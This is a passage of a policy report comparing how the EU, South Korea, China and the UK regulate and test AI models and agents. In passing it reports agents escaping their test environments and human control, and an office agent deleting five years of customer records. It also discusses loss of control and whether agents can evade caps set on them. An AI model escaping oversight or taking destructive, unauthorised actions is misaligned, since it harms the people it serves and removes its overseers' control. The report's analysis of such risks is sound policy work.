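The Act thus includes the idea of AI as an agent, but applies it through product safety rules. The duties fall on whoever supplies the model, and the developer decides which risks are acceptable, much as the hiring firm assesses its own program. The Code is also optional. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers who do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

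The omnibus, by contrast, treats agents for inspection purposes as one more kind of product that needs an inspector with the right training. Its list of codes for the types of AI that outside assessors may be qualified to check includes "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies.

### A regulator that can test models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office could not use its evaluation mandate until then.

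The powers come in stages. Officials can ask a developer for documents and information. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can evaluate the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it. They can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or deeper technical access, including to its source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information, wherever it has its headquarters, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.

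Despite these powers, the AI Office does not have to test every new model, and developers do not need a CE mark to release one. Oddly, before it can be sold, a modest hiring program will need a conformity assessment, which its maker may carry out, while a frontier model can be sold without one. The model's developer must assess its risks, and the regulator may check afterwards.

In the omnibus, the European Union gave the office wider powers over the AI systems it supervises, as distinct from the models inside them. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal offices. They can also order a company to explain its system and provide access to it, and impose daily penalties until it complies.

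The office may not have enough people to use these powers. Its first budget was €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing funds, according to CFG. UK AISI started with £100 million and had no law to enforce. In a report, the think tank Pour Demain judged the EU office's planned staff and budget too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

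CFG also thought the office might find it hard to win companies' trust while enforcing rules against them, and suggested giving the safety research to a new institution. Engineers might speak more freely to testers who cannot fine their employer, but a developer has most reason to refuse a voluntary test when the results might be bad.

### Before the product reaches the market

Most duties in the Act begin when a company places a system or model on the EU market, that is, first makes it available there. For an AI system, they can also begin when a company puts it into service, which includes using its own system in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. Waiting until a product reaches the market makes sense for toys, because a prototype rarely hurts anyone outside the workshop.

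The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development on a system or model before a company markets it or puts it into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. The other covers systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to the recital on AI Act Explorer, other laws still apply to this work, researchers should follow recognised ethical standards, and any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act.

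AI companies use their best models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, cites this case in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* and says it is an open question whether the Act covers such use.

The argument that the Act does not cover models used only inside a company relies on its text. Duties for general-purpose models begin when a model is placed on the market, and the Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then. One recital also exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights.

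Pistillo finds the case for coverage stronger. Staff usually work with a model as part of a larger system that gives it access to code and computers. Under another part of the same recital, a model counts as on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Commission's guidelines also list using a model in internal processes as an example of placing it on the market. If the Act exempted internal models altogether, it would apply to weaker systems inside companies but not to the most capable ones.

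The scientific exemption does not clearly settle the matter either. To interpret it, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research that serves a product. On this comparison, a small model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would probably be exempt, but a model that improves the training of the company's next product would not. The line is blurred because a scientific result may become part of a product a year later, and some pure science is done on a very large scale.

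Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act does not cover the tests a developer runs before anyone puts the model to use. Developers who signed the Code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but that promise applies only to models the Act covers. Under the agent conception, a developer most needs to learn what a model will do during this early period. The Commission reportedly had reason to ask about it in 2026, after agents at two American companies got out of their test environments.

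## South Korea: AI as an industry to build and regulate

South Korea's legislators borrowed much of the EU's design although, unlike the EU, they had no single market to hold together, and they gave more of their statute to promoting a national AI industry than to regulating it. The Korean argument is that one law can do both, because companies invest when they can predict the rules and people use AI when they trust it. According to 조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential committee on AI strategy, made nearly the same argument in November 2026, saying that companies should be able to predict the law and citizens should feel at ease.

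The AI Framework Act appears to draw on the tool, product and infrastructure conceptions of AI in different chapters, with a small part that leans towards the agent conception.

### How one statute came to do two jobs

The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for the Act, through the branch that used to regulate telephone companies. According to Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, the ministry chose an EU-style law for all sectors partly to extend its authority before other ministries could extend theirs, and partly because civic groups and progressive lawmakers would not accept a law that only promoted AI. Officials put promotion and regulation into one bill so that each side had a reason to support it.

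Park is a law professor in Seoul who in 2021 advised the ministry against copying the EU and later helped shape the government's plan for amending the Act, so Park is not a neutral source. But the bill's history supports the idea of a bargain. An early version contained the principle "allow first, regulate later". Civic groups protested, the National Human Rights Commission in 2023 recommended deleting the principle, and the bill lapsed when that parliament ended. The next parliament merged nineteen bills, dropped the principle and renamed "high-risk AI" as "high-impact AI". The chair of the committee that reviewed the merged text asked colleagues to pass it first and fix it later. Parliament passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

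### What the Act offers and what it demands

The promotional chapters treat AI much as the infrastructure conception does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that the government may fund and assist the construction of AI data centres, and that the ministry must support the production and sharing of training data. Legislators have since added to these measures. Under a special law of June 2026, data centre builders get their permits through a single window at the ministry, with time limits, and smaller centres outside the capital region are exempt from the power grid impact assessment (강, 2026, *과기정통부, 'AI 데이터센터 특별법' 하위법령 마련 박차…"AI 3강 도약"*). In October, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026) reported an amendment that requires state-funded projects to put their training data on a public hub.

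The rules for high-impact AI treat it as a product. They cover systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in ten listed areas, from nuclear plants to school grades. Before offering an AI system, a company must check whether it is high-impact, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system is high-impact, the company must manage risks, explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. The Act does not require a CE mark or ban any use of AI outright.

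Korean law requires companies only to "endeavour" to assess how a high-impact AI system affects people's rights, but public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. Companies that do the assessment may therefore win government customers. The incentive is weaker for companies that sell only to private buyers.

The transparency rules are closer to the tool conception, because they help people judge what they are looking at. Companies must tell users that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label generative AI output. A logo on the screen is enough while the content stays inside the service. Downloaded content needs a mark that people or machines can read, and a deepfake needs one that people can recognise. The duty falls on the company that supplies the generator, not on the person who makes the deepfake, who can often crop out a visible mark.

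Foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea if they have total annual sales of at least 1 trillion won, AI sales of at least 10 billion won, an average of a million Korean users in the last quarter of the year, or an earlier fine under the Act.

Fines are capped at 30 million won, about $20,000. The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for a fine: ignoring a ministry order, failing to notify users, and failing to appoint a representative. A developer that neglects its safety duties can therefore be fined for it only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem.

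The ministry is deferring investigations and even these fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". But *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. Companies have therefore had to comply since January 2026, but have faced little risk of a fine if they didn't.

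### A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report the results to the ministry. These duties come closest to the agent conception because they apply whatever the system is for. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called them a world first, though EU developers had been under comparable duties since August 2025.

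The duties apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The EU presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, above 10^25 operations.

A general-purpose model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and offered in both South Korea and the EU would be at half the Korean threshold and five times the European one.

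| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for powerful models | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft |
| Notice to the authorities | None | Notify the Commission; the developer may argue that the model is an exception |
| Documentation | Only if the model goes into a high-impact product | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy |
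| Labelling of generated content | Yes | Yes, for certain output |
| Highest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

South Korea would apply the same rules to the model as to any small chatbot. If a company built it into a hiring or loan program, the high-impact duties could apply to that program, and a large foreign developer would still need a representative. But the ministry would receive no report on what the model can do.

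A dangerous model could also fall below the Korean computation threshold, whereas in the EU the Commission can designate such a model. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft Korean rules that would have covered systems above 10^26 operations or "otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". In the final decree, as Park describes it, the computation test comes first and the other two tests narrow the scope further. Park also objects that training computation is becoming a poorer guide, because newer models gain much of their ability from computation during use.

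When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model had been trained with 10^26 operations, and probably only a few American ones had. The strictest part of the Act therefore applied only to foreign companies, and Korean developers could grow considerably before it covered them. It is unclear whether the ministry chose the threshold for that reason. A Korean developer that sells a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in Europe must still meet the EU's duties.

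### Korea AISI

That last point helps to explain Korea AISI's work. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside the state-run Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), following up on that year's AI summit in Seoul. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Institute Director*, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, a specialist in security and digital ethics, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and no obstacles for Korean companies going abroad. The institute's website lists helping Korean companies compete and expand overseas as part of its mission, along with evaluating risks and researching ways to reduce them. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* compares the institute to a sherpa who goes ahead to find a safe path, so that people can "confidently embrace AI as a reliable partner".

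The institute's first plans aimed to help AI companies. In January 2025, Kim said it would develop a risk management system with LG, Naver, Kakao and others, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. It would not publish its evaluation results. Companies may be more willing to submit models if the results stay private, but the public would not know which systems did badly or whether the tests were hard.

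The institute has mostly published methods and guidance. It has made an AI Risk Map, a catalogue of AI risks, and began discussing it in July 2025 with IST, an American security institute that cites growing concern over "diminishing human control of autonomous systems". ETRI, which hosts the South Korean institute, led the writing of an international standard on testing AI systems that covers data quality, performance and bias.

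The ministry also had Korea AISI draft the guideline on safety duties for systems above 10^26 operations. This was the only guideline the institute wrote for the Act, and at the time it applied only to foreign companies, although the institute mostly advises Korean ones. The ministry kept the power to investigate and to order changes. Korea AISI has a firmer legal footing than J-AISI because the Act names it, but developers can still refuse its evaluations.

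It looks modest in 2026 beside the national programme to build Korean models, chips and computing capacity, often called sovereign AI. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold difference, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). The ratio exaggerates the neglect, because data centres cost far more than test teams in any country. Still, a lawmaker obtained the figures after repeated reports of AI agents escaping human control, and critics cited those reports in asking for more safety funding.

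In November the strategy committee set up seven task forces. One is to test at least ten combinations of Korean models and Korean AI chips and deploy the resulting services at five or more sites. Another has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national action plan to prepare for superintelligence, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The government had begun to plan for AI far more capable than the tools and products its law describes, but it did so through a committee rather than a stronger testing body.

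### The employer and the applicant

Civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, had wanted an EU-style law with banned practices. Their most serious complaint about the Act is that it protects the users of AI systems rather than the people those systems affect. If one company develops a program that ranks job applicants, a second resells it and an employer uses it, the EU Act gives the developer and the employer duties that protect the applicants. In Korea, the ministry's guideline counts the employer as the user, so the developer and the reseller must inform and protect the employer. The Act covers the applicants mainly through a voluntary impact assessment.

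Park calls this a "quasi-utility regime" and traces it partly to the ministry's past as a telephone regulator. Telephone customers need a regulator's protection because they depend on a powerful network company, but an employer that buys a hiring program can usually protect itself by contract. Park prefers the comparison with environmental law, which protects a factory's neighbours as well as its customers. On this reading, the idea of AI as infrastructure shaped even the Act's product rules, though the ministry also simply wanted to spare companies that merely use AI.

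The guideline also narrows what counts as high-impact. It treats hiring software as high-impact only when the process is fully automated, so a program that scores applicants for a human manager will often be excluded, though the EU's draft guidelines could still cover it. The ministry said that few current uses qualified, apart from highly automated self-driving cars, because the rules were aimed at future risks. Yet the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the duties if they comply with transport law.

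The government has accepted part of the criticism. Under its AI action plan, finalized in February 2026, the ministry is to amend the Act to protect "affected persons" and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and companies that use AI. From February 2027, a separate law will require public bodies to assess the impact of their own AI. That law would not cover private employers.

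### Vague categories

Companies complain more about not knowing whether the Act applies to them than about its strictness. By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a harder case, which the lawyer Kang Ji-won raised at a seminar in November. A bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it offers customers loans, not AI. It would then not "provide" AI and would have no duties at all, not even to tell applicants that a machine assessed them. Kang did not say that this argument would succeed, only that the law should rule it out. Here the two groups of critics want much the same thing, since applicants cannot contest a decision without knowing that AI played a part in it. It is also unclear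 whether setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically counts as high-impact.

The government has responded by clarifying the rules without slowing down. It aims to finish revising the high-impact guideline by January 2027, and by mid-2027 at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The minimum grace period also ends in January, so unless the ministry extends it, fines could begin before companies know what the categories mean.

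AI agents are harder to fit into the Act. The office agent that deleted five years of customer records would probably fall outside the high-impact list, and its maker would have to do little more than notify the firm that it ran on AI. At the same seminar, Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly, said the Act does not adequately divide responsibility between developers and operators or help victims get compensation. Jung wanted records detailed enough to reconstruct an accident and a list of agent actions that need prior human approval. Jung also wanted the costs studied before any new rules are made.

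Some lawmakers wanted to move faster. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August. One would make companies set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. Another would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety. Both would move the Act towards the agent conception. The strategy committee's November principles favour clarifying existing duties over adding new ones, except for misuse that endangers people's lives or basic rights and that existing law cannot handle. That exception may not cover an agent that causes harm without anyone misusing it.

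## China: AI as infrastructure

China has no general AI law like South Korea's. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, saw no sign that one was imminent. Officials govern AI through national plans, rules for particular kinds of online service, and technical standards. The plans fit the infrastructure conception best. The rules for chatbots treat AI as a service that produces content, and the provider must show that the content is acceptable before the public sees it. This is closer to the product conception, although the provider's duties are more like a publisher's than a manufacturer's. As elsewhere, both labels are interpretations.

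### Development and security as one task

The Chinese government argues that growth and stability depend on each other. One core principle of its plan for 2026 to 2030, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, is to "pursue development in a secure environment" and to strengthen security through development. Growth funds security and keeps people employed, while disorder would stop growth. According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), China's leaders also hope that AI can ease the effects of an ageing population and falling prices. If so, spreading AI too slowly is itself a risk to stability, and the state is responsible for both spreading it and dealing with its failures.

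AI Plus is China's main programme for spreading AI. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, told every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) set a target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, but does not include a method for measuring adoption.

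Planners treat computing power much as they treat electricity. Under AI Plus, officials are to coordinate data, computing, power supply and networks across the country. Data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheap, are to serve the crowded east coast. The Five-Year Plan adds nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power, and lower computing costs for small firms. KrASIA's *China's roadmap to integrate AI across its economy through 2035* interprets AI Plus as a shift from treating AI as a tool for industry to treating it as critical infrastructure. The adoption targets still fit the idea of AI as a tool, since they count what people use. Japan and South Korea are building data centres too, so China differs more in how far the state plans the whole system.

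Commentators disagree about how much weight the new plan gives to AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone remarkably subdued for a country whose developers made seven of the 28 smartest language models on one index. Concordia AI counts 30 mentions of AI and finds the subject far more prominent than in the previous plan. These accounts are compatible because the earlier plan treated AI mainly as frontier research and the new one treats it mainly as something for industries to use. The new plan also cautiously mentions exploring paths to general AI, but the Chinese term does not necessarily mean what "AGI" means in English.

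The last of the fourteen clauses in AI Plus deals with safety. It covers opaque models, hallucinations and biased algorithms, and calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, much as a government prepares for epidemics. The Communist Party's leaders had already linked AI safety to epidemics in July 2024, when they set the goal of an AI safety supervision system alongside measures on pandemics and cybersecurity (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

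### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), so translators have to choose between them. China's national standard for generative AI has "security" in its own English title. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, changed this to "safety" in its translation because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems.

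A Chinese document on AI safety may begin by discussing subversion because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. The Five-Year Plan ranks political security first among all kinds of *anquan* and defines it as the security of state power, the political system and ideology. An official who promises *anquan* for AI could therefore mean that a chatbot gives reliable medical advice, that hackers cannot break into it, or that it will not criticise the party.

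"Controllable" also has two meanings. The planners want an "independent, controllable" supply of hardware and software, meaning one that foreign governments cannot cut off. In rules on AI agents, the same English word refers to control over what the agent does.

Chinese regulators can still be precise about risks despite the shared word *anquan*. When the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, listed the dangers of AI agents in 2026, it named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over behaviour separately. An analyst therefore has to look at what tests a Chinese text calls for, since the word alone shows little about which risks it means.

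### Filing a chatbot

Chinese law treated AI as a producer of content before AI Plus. Regulators wrote rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Their immediate priority, according to Singer and colleagues, was "content security", meaning keeping AI output from disturbing the information the party manages. The final 2023 rules were milder than the draft and gave development and security equal emphasis.

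Under the 2023 measures, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing (*bei'an*) before releasing a general chatbot to the public. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, details the tests and supports the filing process. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and a standards seller's page still listed it as valid in March 2026.

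The company samples each source of training data before and after collection, and drops any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters the data, writes its own question banks and tests the model on them.

| What the company checks | Minimum size of the check | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images; 10% of the data by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
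| Answers to risky questions | A bank of 2,000 questions; 1,000 drawn for a check by hand and 1,000 for a check by software | 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | A bank of 500; 300 drawn | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | A bank of 500; 300 drawn | Refuses at most 5% |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern politics and public order, from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve more cover commercial wrongs, such as copyright infringement, and harm to individuals, such as invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter mainly where the service supports critical infrastructure, medicine, finance or similar work. The company needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others,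 and it must update the question banks every month.

A 90% pass rate would accept 100 bad answers in 1,000, but it applies to the model's raw output, before any filter in the finished service. The company must also screen what users type, using keywords or software classifiers, and tell users that it will suspend them if they repeatedly enter banned material. Staff must monitor the service after launch.

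Some of the questions that the model must not refuse are about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse every sensitive question, because the chatbot must give acceptable answers to these.

The company must assess the model again after an important update. It must also keep backups and recovery plans so that the service stays available. This is one of the few places where the standard, which is otherwise about content, reflects the idea of AI as infrastructure.

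The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, according to Tech Jack Solutions. A company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy the regulator in some other way. CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts, such as those on personal data and copyright, while Chinese developers compete so hard and release models so quickly.

The 31 risks in the standard do not include a model helping someone build a weapon or evading human control. The standard has companies inspect models for backdoors, but most of its tests are about what a chatbot says. According to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, the first draft of an earlier technical document mentioned AI deception and biological weapons as long-term risks. The committee left them out of its first draft of the national standard based on that document.

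### A network in place of an institute

China presented its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name calls it a network, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out. The members are existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. The network uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number.

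CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do. CAICT runs a test platform called Fangsheng, which checks for bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". The Shanghai laboratory built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests covering help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as well as toxic content. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of such tests in China is sometimes unclear.

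This form suggests that the network exists mainly to speak for China abroad. Its website describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?*. After Chinese representatives attended Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete to become China's safety institute. A network let the government avoid choosing among them, and let China join the discussion without placing new testing duties on its own developers.

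Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* suggests that CnAISDA's loose form, with no secretariat or executive body, may show that Chinese institutions lacked a leader on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted. The form alone does not prove this, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing bodies. The Cyberspace Administration's powers are better evidence. It already decided which chatbots could be released to the public, so China had less need for a new body to test them.

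The network's agenda is more ambitious than its structure. Singer and colleagues note that it concentrates on catastrophic risks, which some newer institutes have moved away from. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and one of the figures behind the network, said in 2024 that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. In July 2025, members released a new version of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at a meeting the network hosted. According to the technology news site IT之家, this version added the prevention of frontier risks, and CAICT planned to follow it with disclosure and testing.

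A year later, CnAISDA was still working mainly through meetings, including a closed-door discussion on testing and standards for frontier AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026)).

### Loss of control in two frameworks

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies do not have to follow. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration issued the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. One of those bodies, the standards committee TC260, also drafted the standard for chatbots.

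| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Named as a risk | A governance principle as well; human control heads a new list of principles for trustworthy AI |
| Weapons | AI may lower the barriers to biological and chemical weapons | Developers should keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training |
| Open models | No authoritative discussion | Flaws may spread from a base model to products built on it; criminals may train malicious versions |
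| Work | A brief, vague reference | A warning that demand for traditional labour is falling significantly |
| Grading of risks | None | By a system's intelligence, its application and the scale of use |

The second version calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decisions. It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures limit what an AI system can do, but they depend on people noticing the emergency and on the switch working.

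Chinese experts close to the process saw the change as important. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the second version had brought existential risks into policy. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai laboratory described the second version's aims as protecting national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang treated all three as part of one bottom line, as the concept of *anquan* usually does.

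### Agents and companions

In 2026 regulators extended their rules beyond chatbots that answer questions. In March they required organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. In April five agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction, such as AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, providers must assess safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

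Officials worried about how AI companions affect their users. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names emotional dependence and information security among the growing risks. The older concern with content remained, and the draft rules would have barred providers from generating material that endangers national security, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). But a chatbot could answer every question in the national standard acceptably and still leave a lonely teenager dependent on it, so regulators had to look beyond individual answers.

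On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration and two other departments issued policy guidelines on AI agents, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. The departments want developers to distinguish between three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say, and agents must not do anything users have not authorised.

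In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may work and can require filing, testing and recalls. For office work and entertainment, they will rely mostly on companies' self-assessments and platform rules. The guidelines also propose a system to register agents and give them digital identities, so that they can find and recognise one another and make payments. Geopolitechs takes this as a sign that China now treats agents as future digital infrastructure. But the departments call agents a form of "products and services" in the guidelines and borrow the recall from product law.

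Unlike the 2023 measures, the guidelines could apply to the office agent that deleted five years of customer records. The developer should have classed deleting irreplaceable records as a decision for the user, or at least one that needed permission. But office work counts as low-risk, so the company would probably have done its own assessment, and no official would have tested the agent.

"Loss of control" also has a narrower meaning in China than in discussions of human extinction. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official links it to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think catastrophic scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions. These experts argue that, in practice, people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access and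 shut it down.

These caps are a reasonable safeguard against an agent that makes mistakes within its limits. They are weaker against one that finds a way around those limits, because they can be relied on only if someone has tested whether the agent can evade them. The departments propose research on such tests and say they will explore a system for evaluating agents' security, but they have not yet set pass marks like those for chatbots.

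### Content control and frontier risk

China's binding AI rules support sceptics' argument that Chinese AI safety is mainly content control. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of these rules and expect that to continue. The only specific dangers listed in the Five-Year Plan's section on AI regulation were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Even official support for CnAISDA may owe more to China's wish to join global discussions than to fear of AI.

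"Content control" is too narrow a description even of the chatbot standard. Most of the 31 risks it lists, such as discrimination, defamation and copyright infringement, would be familiar to a European regulator. The rules on AI companions cover psychological harm that a user may suffer from a politically harmless conversation.

Evidence of real concern about frontier risk goes back several years. In 2021, advisers to the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, judged that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that spring, warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.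 At the 2026 parliamentary session, the industry minister put special emphasis on safety and said AI must "remain under the control of people".

Speeches are easy to make, so what happened to the framework after publication is better evidence. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI content, were in force within a year. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Official guidance now addresses frontier risk, and the standards may do so next. The tests required to file a chatbot do not yet cover it, so the sceptics are still right about those.

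The two concerns also overlap. As Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control, so leaders who cared only about political order would still have a reason to prevent it.

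## The United Kingdom: AI as a potential agent

British officials argued that nobody can write a complete list of a new frontier model's risks, because even its developer does not know in advance what it will be able to do. They concluded that the state needs its own scientists to find out. Chinese companies, by contrast, test a chatbot against a list of known risks before releasing it. Of the four conceptions of AI, the agent conception fits the British argument best, because it treats a model as something people have to investigate. This is an interpretation, as with the other countries, and it describes the British institute much better than the rest of British AI policy.

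### The argument for state scientists

Engineers train a language model on a very large amount of text rather than programming its abilities one by one. They then examine what it has learned, and may miss something. The OECD points out that it is hard to predict how a model will respond to unfamiliar inputs or to find the upper limit of its abilities, and that connecting it to other software may extend those abilities. Developers run their own tests but have no shared quality standard for them.

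This shows that somebody should test the models, but not that the state should. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) observes that American non-profits already do similar work and increasingly compete with UK AISI. UK AISI replies that state testers can also draw on national security information. To judge whether a model's advice on a toxin is dangerous, for example, a tester has to know which step of the process is hard, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret.

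Much of UK AISI's testing is compatible with regarding AI as a tool, because it covers misuse. A model that is good at hacking, for example, is dangerous mainly because a criminal might use it. Testers need to regard AI as a potential agent only when they ask whether a model does things that nobody asked it to do, or hides what it can do.

### From the white paper to the institute

In its March 2023 white paper, the government proposed no new AI regulator and left existing ones to apply principles such as safety and fairness. This approach suits software with a known use, such as a diagnostic program, which falls to the medicines regulator. But no regulator was clearly responsible for examining a general-purpose model that thousands of firms might build into their products.

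The UK government created the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It soon renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023 turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published before that month's summit at Bletchley Park, already listed loss of control, along with misuse and societal harms, as a risk the summit should address. The government also asked companies to publish their safety policies, but did not legally require them to.

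Britain therefore ended up with regulators that had legal powers over particular uses of AI but no laboratory for frontier models, and a separate institute that had such a laboratory but no legal powers.

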